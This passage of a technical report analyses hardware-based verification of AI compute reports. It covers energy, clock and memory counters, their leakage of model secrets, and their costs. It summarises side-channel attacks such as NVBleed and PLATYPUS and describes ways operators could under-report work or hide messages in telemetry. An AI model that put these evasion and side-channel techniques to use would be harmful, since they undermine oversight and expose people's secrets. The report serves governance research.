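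If the chip could report its clock speed securely, it could probably report its active cycles securely too, and the verifier could use the tighter cycle check instead. So combining energy, re-running and clock speed matters most when the verifier has no trusted readings from inside the chip, for example while it waits for new hardware.

### Limits of the A100 measurements

All the measurements come from seven chips of one model in one computing centre. The formulas would apply to any chip, but the numbers may not. The term s is a ratio of energies, so it would stay the same on a newer chip that used half as much energy for every kind of operation. It would change if the newer chip improved efficiency more for some formats than for others. Nobody appears to have published the same measurements for an H100 or a B200.

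Although the calculation assumes an external meter, the energy figures come from the chip's own NVML counter. NVIDIA publishes no accuracy figure for that counter on the A100, so Kimpson and colleagues used the 5% that its documentation gives for power readings on much older chips. A meter on the power cable would have its own calibration error and also measure power-supply losses and some of the power used for cooling. Both would widen the range of overhead and raise the bound.

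The clock speed couldn't be varied, so the true range of energy per declared operation is probably wider than 1.10–2.19 pJ, and the lowest energy per undeclared operation may be below 0.51 pJ. Either error would make the 1.16 figure too low. Assuming that every quantity reaches its most favourable value at the same time tends to make it too high.

There is also no bound for a whole data centre. Each chip has its own time limit and its own declared share, and the operator decides how to divide the declared work among the chips. Adding up the bounds for individual chips would require knowing that split, and Kimpson and colleagues leave the problem open. Their simulations of a whole data centre's power and Kimpson's recordings of supply current don't fill this gap, because both show what kind of work a chip is doing but not how much.

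### What memory, link and clock readings might add

The calculation uses only total energy. A verifier with trusted readings of memory traffic, link traffic and clock speed could more accurately estimate how much energy the declared work should have used.

The best evidence for this comes from *Joule is FLOP* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2026). The researchers predicted the energy of matrix multiplications on a B200 running near its 1,000 W limit, first with the simplest method, a fixed energy per operation, and then by giving their model more information.

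| Information used to predict energy | Average error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Number of operations only | 5.89% | 25.14% |
| Also counts of other events, such as bytes moved | 2.32% | 10.49% |
| Also how voltage changes with clock speed | 0.95% | 3.97% |
| Also which parts of the chip the data passed through | 0.69% | 2.39% |

The largest prediction error matters more to a verifier than the average error, because a dishonest operator would look for the cases where the prediction is worst. Counting bytes and other events more than halved the largest error, and accounting for clock speed more than halved it again.

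However, none of the runs involved cheating, and the event counts came from a detailed profiler that the researchers ran separately. They also had to refit the model for each card and each kind of data it processed. The operator controls the data values, and none of the added readings measures them.

If trusted readings on the A100 removed the effects of clock speed and memory location but not the 1.88-fold effect of data values, the energy per declared operation could still range from about 1.16 to 2.19 pJ. The formula then gives a bound of 1.13, barely below 1.16. For a program that uses memory heavily, the memory reading would help more, because the range without it would be much wider.

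The per-byte energy figures from Karfakis and colleagues give a rough idea of which readings matter. In the earlier example, an H100 running for a day moved 87 PB to and from memory and 8.6 PB over its links. At their A100 figures of 105 pJ per byte for memory and 64 pJ per byte for links, memory traffic would account for 9.1 MJ, about a fifth of the energy above overhead, and link traffic for only 0.55 MJ, about 1%. A memory reading is therefore far more useful than a link reading for an energy check, which fits the V100 experiment, where link data didn't make the estimates any more accurate.

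Karfakis and colleagues predicted the energy of A100 training and inference runs from modelled counts of operations and bytes, to within 3.0–6.8% on average. They also found that runs of nearly the same length could differ in energy by up to 6.6 times, so a verifier can infer little about a run's energy from its length without knowing what the chip was doing. They too tested only honest runs.

A verifier might also narrow the bound by looking at how the power reading changes over time, because a chip can't change its power or clock speed instantly and an operator may have committed to a schedule in advance. Kimpson and colleagues expect a verifier could learn more from this than from total energy, but they didn't test it. No one has repeated their matched runs with a verifier who also had trusted memory, link and clock readings, so the effect of those readings on the gap between 0.41 and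 1.16 hasn't been measured.

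## What extra counters reveal and what they cost

Trusted readings of memory traffic, link traffic and clock speed might help catch false reports that an energy check would miss. They would also reveal more to the verifier about what the operator is building. O'Gara and colleagues expect companies to worry about trade secrets, and warn that governments could use reporting from inside the chip for surveillance.

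Ratio checks make this conflict hard to avoid, because the range of ratios expected from honest reports narrows only when the verifier knows more about the work. Enskat and Wiesner cut their error in predicting power to around 1% by accounting for each run's number format and batch size. A verifier who wanted that accuracy would have to ask the operator for both settings or infer them from the readings.

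### What an outsider could learn from each quantity

The operation total, which the law requires, reveals little beyond itself. In ordinary language-model training, it is about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so it reveals the product of those two numbers but not either one alone. Anyone who knows one can calculate the other. For example, Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which implies about 15.6 trillion training tokens.

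Separate counts for each kernel reveal much more. The code sept-usc published with Wave demonstrates how the operations in matrix-multiplication kernels change with a Llama model's width and number of layers. According to Rahman and Tajdari, Wave can identify inference workloads with 87–93% accuracy from 24 counters per kernel. Wave can check a model's size only because the counters carry this information.

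Active cycles show how efficiently a developer uses its chips, which competitors would like to know. Dividing operations by active cycles also reveals the number format, and energy per operation is a second clue to it.

Memory traffic depends on the model's dimensions, so reporting it can reveal information about them. The Wave code compares the bytes that attention layers load with the number a model of the claimed size should load. Mixture-of-experts models carry a more serious risk. Gargiulo and Kulp cite two studies that reconstructed users' text from records of which sub-networks the model used for each token. A byte total doesn't include that information, so this attack needs far more detailed readings than a compute report would contain.

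Link traffic can reveal a model's size. Suppose eight chips each hold a full copy of a 7-billion-parameter model and combine their gradients (the corrections to the weights) after every step. With 16-bit gradients and the usual ring-shaped exchange, each chip sends about 24.5 GB per step. An outsider who saw the traffic from one step could calculate the number of parameters. Larger models are split across chips in ways that complicate this calculation, but the traffic still depends on the model's structure.

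In *NVBleed*, Zhang, Nazaraliyev and colleagues (2025) tested how much an intruder could learn from these links, using a machine with eight P100 GPUs and a Google cloud server with eight V100s. A spy program ran on one GPU while another user's program ran on a neighbouring one. Some of NVIDIA's link counters add up the traffic of every program on a shared link, so the spy could see the other user's transfers. It could also detect them by timing its own transfers, which slowed down when the link was busy.

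The researchers recorded 18 programs (eight molecular simulations and ten neural networks in training) 50 times each. They trained standard classifiers on 80% of the recordings and tested them on the rest. The table gives the best F1 score for each setup. F1 combines how many programs the classifier found and how often it was right, and 100% is a perfect score.

| GPUs running the program | Machine | Timing only | Timing and link counters |
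|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | P100 | 82.7% | 92.2% |
| 2 | V100 | 96.8% | 97.8% |
| 4 | P100 | 88.0% | 95.4% |
| 4 | V100 | 89.2% | 88.6% |
| 8 | P100 | 82.3% | 90.9% |
| 8 | V100 | 73.4% | 85.4% |

In another test, the spy had to tell which of 50 cartoon characters the other user was rendering. It reached 91.6% with both kinds of signal, and 88.6% when the two users were in separate virtual machines.

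These classifiers chose from a short list of programs they had already seen. Zhang and colleagues tested only the first two generations of NVLink and left recovering a network's layer sizes to future work. Unlike the spy, a verifier would get the counters openly from the operator. The result is still a good guide to how much information a frequently read byte count contains.

Power readings reveal the most when they are taken at a high rate. Rahman and Tajdari cite a 2022 study by Maia and colleagues that recovered the structure of neural networks from the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable. Gargiulo and Kulp cite that study and two 2026 studies of electromagnetic emissions, led by Xiao and Horváth, as work that has recovered architectures and weights. They also clamped their own probe around a GPU's power cable. In their recordings of training on the H200, the forward pass, backward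 pass and optimizer update appear as separate phases, so an outsider could probably work out the length of a training step. An off-chip meter fast enough to recognise training may therefore also be fast enough to expose trade secrets.

### What averages over hours hide

A daily total depends on both the size of each step and the number of steps. In the earlier example of an H100 running for a day, the links carried 8.6 PB, which would fit about 351,000 steps of the 7-billion-parameter model or half as many steps of a model twice the size. A trace with many samples per step would show the size and number of steps separately, because each exchange would appear as its own burst.

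Slower sampling reduces leakage gradually. When Zhang and colleagues limited the spy to one reading a second, its F1 score for the cartoon characters fell but stayed above 40%, compared with 2% for guessing. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier also worked well with one sample in 256. Modestly thinning a trace therefore preserves detection, and probably much of the leak too. An hourly average is 3,600 times coarser than one reading a second, and nobody appears to have measured what someone could still learn about a model from it.

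Hourly totals would still show when a large run started, how many chips it used and when it stopped. A company may not mind a regulator knowing this, but rival states might strongly object to each other knowing it, because the timing and scale of a training run are useful intelligence.

### How chip makers have restricted their counters

Intel processors have an energy counter called RAPL (Running Average Power Limit), which updates about every millisecond. In 2020 Moritz Lipp and other researchers published PLATYPUS, an attack that used these readings to learn what a program was doing, since data values affect energy use. The attack worked even on programs inside SGX, a protected area of the processor meant to keep secrets from the computer's administrator.

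Intel (2020) published a security advisory on 10 November, with updates for the Linux driver and for the processors' microcode (their built-in control code). The Linux change stopped ordinary users from reading the energy counter. That didn't protect SGX, where the administrator may be the attacker, so Intel also filtered the readings whenever SGX was on. Intel's *Running Average Power Limit Energy Reporting* describes three versions of this filter.

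| Version | What the filter does | Gap from the unfiltered reading |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Estimates energy from the processor's activity, without using the measured value | 0–50% over one second |
| 2021 | Adds random noise and changes how often the reading updates | Standard deviation typically under 2% over one second, 5–15% over a tenth of a second |
| 2024, server chips | Adds noise that grows with the power draw | May be larger at full power |

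The first version would have badly weakened an energy check. If an honest reading could be 50% too high, the verifier would have to raise its limit on energy per operation by half, and an operator could then leave a third of its operations out of the report even if nothing else was uncertain.

The second version is much less harmful. Intel says unfiltered readings at high power ordinarily vary by about 5–10%, which is more than the filter adds over one second. Independent noise of 2% per second would also average out to about 0.03% over an hour.

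Averaging wouldn't remove a bias, however. In Intel's example, a program uses 169 or 171 joules depending on its data, but the filter might report anything from 165 to 185 joules. If the reported values were spread evenly over that range, their average would be 175 joules, about 3% too high. In *RAPL, SGX and energy filtering*, Tarara switched the filter on for an idle two-processor server and recorded it for five minutes. The readings became extremely noisy and their average rose. Tarara considered the signal unusable and suspected that even long averages might not help. The test covered only one idle machine, but if every processor shares an unknown error, checking more chips can't fix it.

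Intel's filter changes only the readings that software can see. The processor still uses the accurate, unfiltered values to manage its own power, so a check that ran inside the chip could use them without releasing them.

NVIDIA's H100 and Blackwell chips offer confidential computing, a mode that encrypts a customer's data so that the machine's owner can't read it. According to NVIDIA's white paper on the feature, the full mode disables performance counters because they could help an attacker infer what the chip is doing. Developers can use a separate mode that keeps the encryption but unblocks the counters. The chips also let the server's management processor read only anonymous information about the card's health.

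Confidential mode gives a verifier of compute reports half of what a protected read path needs, because it lets a chip prove its identity and show which firmware it is running. But turning it on removes the detailed counters that the path would carry. Petrie and Aarne also point out that the current version blocks other devices from reading the GPU's memory directly, which would hinder an added guarantee processor. NVIDIA built the mode to protect a customer from the machine's owner, and it doesn't cover sophisticated physical attacks, so it wasn't meant for a case where the owner is the suspect.

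Blocking counters doesn't necessarily stop the leak. NVIDIA released an optional driver patch in 2019 that restricts access to them, but Zhang and colleagues note that cloud customers can install an older driver. When the researchers stopped using the link counters and estimated traffic from timing alone, the spy still identified the cartoon characters with an F1 score above 83%. Removing the counters may therefore deprive the verifier of its readings while an attacker can still estimate them with slightly less accuracy.

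Processor makers face the same problem with trusted execution environments, which are protected areas like SGX. Weissteiner, Rauscher and colleagues report in *TEEcorrelate* that Intel restricts performance counters for these environments, which limits the owner's ability to detect anomalies, while AMD leaves the counters open, which exposes the environments to attack. They propose a defence that weakens the attacks while keeping the counters informative. A similar defence for AI chips would suit a verifier better than either restricting the counters or leaving them open.

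### Checking readings without disclosing them

The most private method compares the counters inside the secure processor and releases only whether the report passed. In the flexHEG proposal, the guarantee processor checks rules automatically so that auditors never see details of the model. Petrie and Aarne compare this to a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to prove a statement without disclosing anything else.

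A single pass-or-fail answer reveals very little, but a verifier who could change the limit and rerun the check could halve the possible range each time. About seven runs would locate a reading to within 1% of the original range. To prevent this, both parties would have to agree on the limits in advance. Petrie and Aarne's design supports this because its guarantee processor accepts new rules only when enough of the agreed stakeholders have approved them.

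Pass-or-fail answers also make a verifier less sensitive to small omissions across a fleet. In the earlier illustration, 10,000 chips each have an independent error of 5%, and 0.1% of honest results cause a false alarm. Counting failed chips would reliably reveal an omission of about 1.7% of the operations on every chip, while averaging the chips' actual results would reveal one of 0.24%. Secure processors could avoid most of this loss by combining their results privately and releasing one verdict for the whole fleet.

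The larger problem is that both sides have to trust the processor that runs the check. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey which found that no single method of inspecting a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a capable adversary. Such an adversary could, for example, sabotage design blocks bought from other companies, alter individual transistors, or swap one piece of silicon for another inside the package. Nobody can patch these flaws after the chips are in use.

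The operator could use less new hardware by reporting only each chip's total operations, cycles, bytes and joules once an hour or once a day. The ratio checks would still work because they need only sums, but a brief omission would have less effect on the averages. The verifier would also lose the patterns over time that Rahman and Tajdari's classifier used to identify the kind of work. Totals are therefore reasonable for measuring how much computing the chips did, but inadequate when the operator might be lying about what the chips ran.

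Cryptography can produce fleet-wide totals without anyone seeing the figures for single chips. *Penrose* (2025) describes a system that lets chip makers collect performance profiles from customers' GPUs. It uses additive homomorphic encryption, which allows a server to add up encrypted numbers it can't read. One small cloud server could handle 100,000 GPUs. In compute reports, however, a sum hides a mismatch on a few chips, and encryption doesn't correct false readings.

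The third method takes the hashing scheme that Cankaya and colleagues proposed for network traffic and applies it to the chips' own detailed records. The operator sends the verifier a hash of each record and later discloses the records that the verifier picks at random. If a tenth of the records contained violations, a sample of 29 would have a 95% chance of including at least one, although the verifier would still have to recognise it.

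Even a small random sample of records could reveal a lot about a model, because a training run repeats almost the same step throughout. One detailed minute could disclose nearly as much as a thousand, so secrets could leak even if the verifier opens only 29 of the roughly 2.1 billion chip-minutes of records that a cluster of 16,384 chips produces in 90 days. Cankaya and colleagues plan for opened data to go to a secure facility that checks it without showing it to the verifier's staff.

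Commitment requires less trust in hardware than the other two methods, but it does not protect against a reading that was already false when the operator committed to it. It therefore works best with a protected read path or an off-chip meter.

Detailed telemetry can also help an operator smuggle information out. Cankaya and colleagues list GPU temperatures, fan speeds, power-supply readings and precise timestamps as data that nobody can reproduce exactly, so an operator could hide a message in them. They expect an agreement to limit how much of this data leaves the data centre, which is another reason to prefer coarse reports.

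### Overhead and upkeep

The overhead of reading counters depends mostly on the level of detail. Wave's profiling tool, Nsight Compute, has an overhead of 1,200–5,300%, so an hour's work would take 13 to 54 hours. *Over the Memory Wall, Into the Instruction Wall* (2026), a study of data processing on GPUs, explains that the tool runs each kernel many times to collect a large set of readings. A lighter NVIDIA tool, which mainly records when each kernel and memory copy starts and ends, added almost no overhead.

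*WarpGuard* (2026) found a similar trade-off when tracing the path GPU programs take through their code to detect hijacking. On one benchmark with 2.5 billion trace records, logging whole functions instead of every short block of instructions cut the overhead from 9.3× to 1.3×. Neither kind of tracing would be tolerable for months of training, so a practical ratio check would have to rely on always-on readings such as those from NVML.

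Confidential computing may also add little overhead. NVIDIA measured minimal loss of throughput when it served a 397-billion-parameter model in this mode on Blackwell Ultra chips. The result may not hold for training, which sends much more data between chips. Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that developers would accept an extra cost of 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% to satisfy a regulation and 20% if senior leaders supported the scheme.

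Signing and storing the readings is easy if the verifier uses only slow counters. The almost four trillion values in the earlier example of 100,000 chips would take about 31 terabytes (TB) at eight bytes each. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (2024), a paper on auditing private machine learning, gives the size of a common type of digital signature as 64 bytes. Signing every reading separately would add about 250 TB, but hashing each chip's readings once a minute and signing only the hash would add only 0.8 TB.

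A fast current trace, at 10 million samples a second and two bytes per sample, would produce 1.7 TB a day per chip. Keeping one sample in 256 would reduce this to 6.8 GB, but 100,000 chips would still produce about 675 TB a day.

The limits on bytes and joules per operation need more attention than the data, because every new chip changes them. When Rahman and Tajdari trained their classifier on one GPU model and tested it on another, it was right more than 90% of the time if both were data-centre chips, but classifiers trained on consumer chips often scored below 50% on data-centre ones. Adding recordings from the tested chip to the training data raised accuracy on undisguised work to 100%. The limits would also need fresh measurements for each new chip, and several sets would apply at once. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate that an older generation of chips remains useful for leading AI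 development for 2.7 to 3.9 years after its replacement arrives.

False alarms do more harm when the check is private. An operator who fails a pass-or-fail test can usually clear itself only by opening its records, which is the disclosure it wanted to avoid. A hostile verifier could set off alarms on purpose to obtain those records. To limit this, the parties could agree to start any investigation with the ratio that failed and to examine detailed records only inside a secure facility, but the verifier would then need more time to establish a real violation.

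### Gains, leaks and costs by quantity

In the table, "measured" marks results from experiments and calculations based on them, and "judged" marks untested inferences. None of the measured gains comes from a test on falsified counter readings.

| Quantity | Likely gain in detection | Leakage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | High, because a protected count needs no conversion (judged) | Low for a total (judged); counts per kernel vary with a model's width and layers (measured) | New hardware for a protected total (judged); 13–54 times the running time with Wave's profiling tool (measured) |
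| Active cycles | High if the verifier knows the number format; estimated utilisation within 1–3 points (measured) | Efficiency, and the number format when combined with operations (judged) | Small to read, but needs a protected read path (judged) |
| Memory bytes | Moderate; with counts of other events, cut the largest error in predicted energy from 25% to 10% (measured) | Bytes loaded by attention layers depend on the model's size (measured) | Small for running totals (judged) |
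| Link bytes | None for estimating operations on V100s (measured); some for finding unreported chips (judged) | High for frequent readings; with timing, identified 18 programs with F1 up to 98% (measured) | Small for running totals (judged) |
| Energy total | Moderate; leaves room for undeclared work of 0.41 to 1.16 of an A100's capacity (measured) | Low for hourly totals (judged) | Almost none through NVML (measured); an off-chip meter needs installing and guarding (judged) |
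| Clock speed | High if the verifier also re-runs the declared work; cuts the bound from about 1 to 0.34 (measured) | Low (judged) | Almost none through NVML (measured); no trusted source yet (judged) |
| Fast trace of supply current | High for the kind of work, with 97% accuracy on undisguised runs (measured); none for the amount (judged) | High; similar signals have exposed model architectures (measured) | A probe on each chip, on-site monitoring and large storage (judged) |
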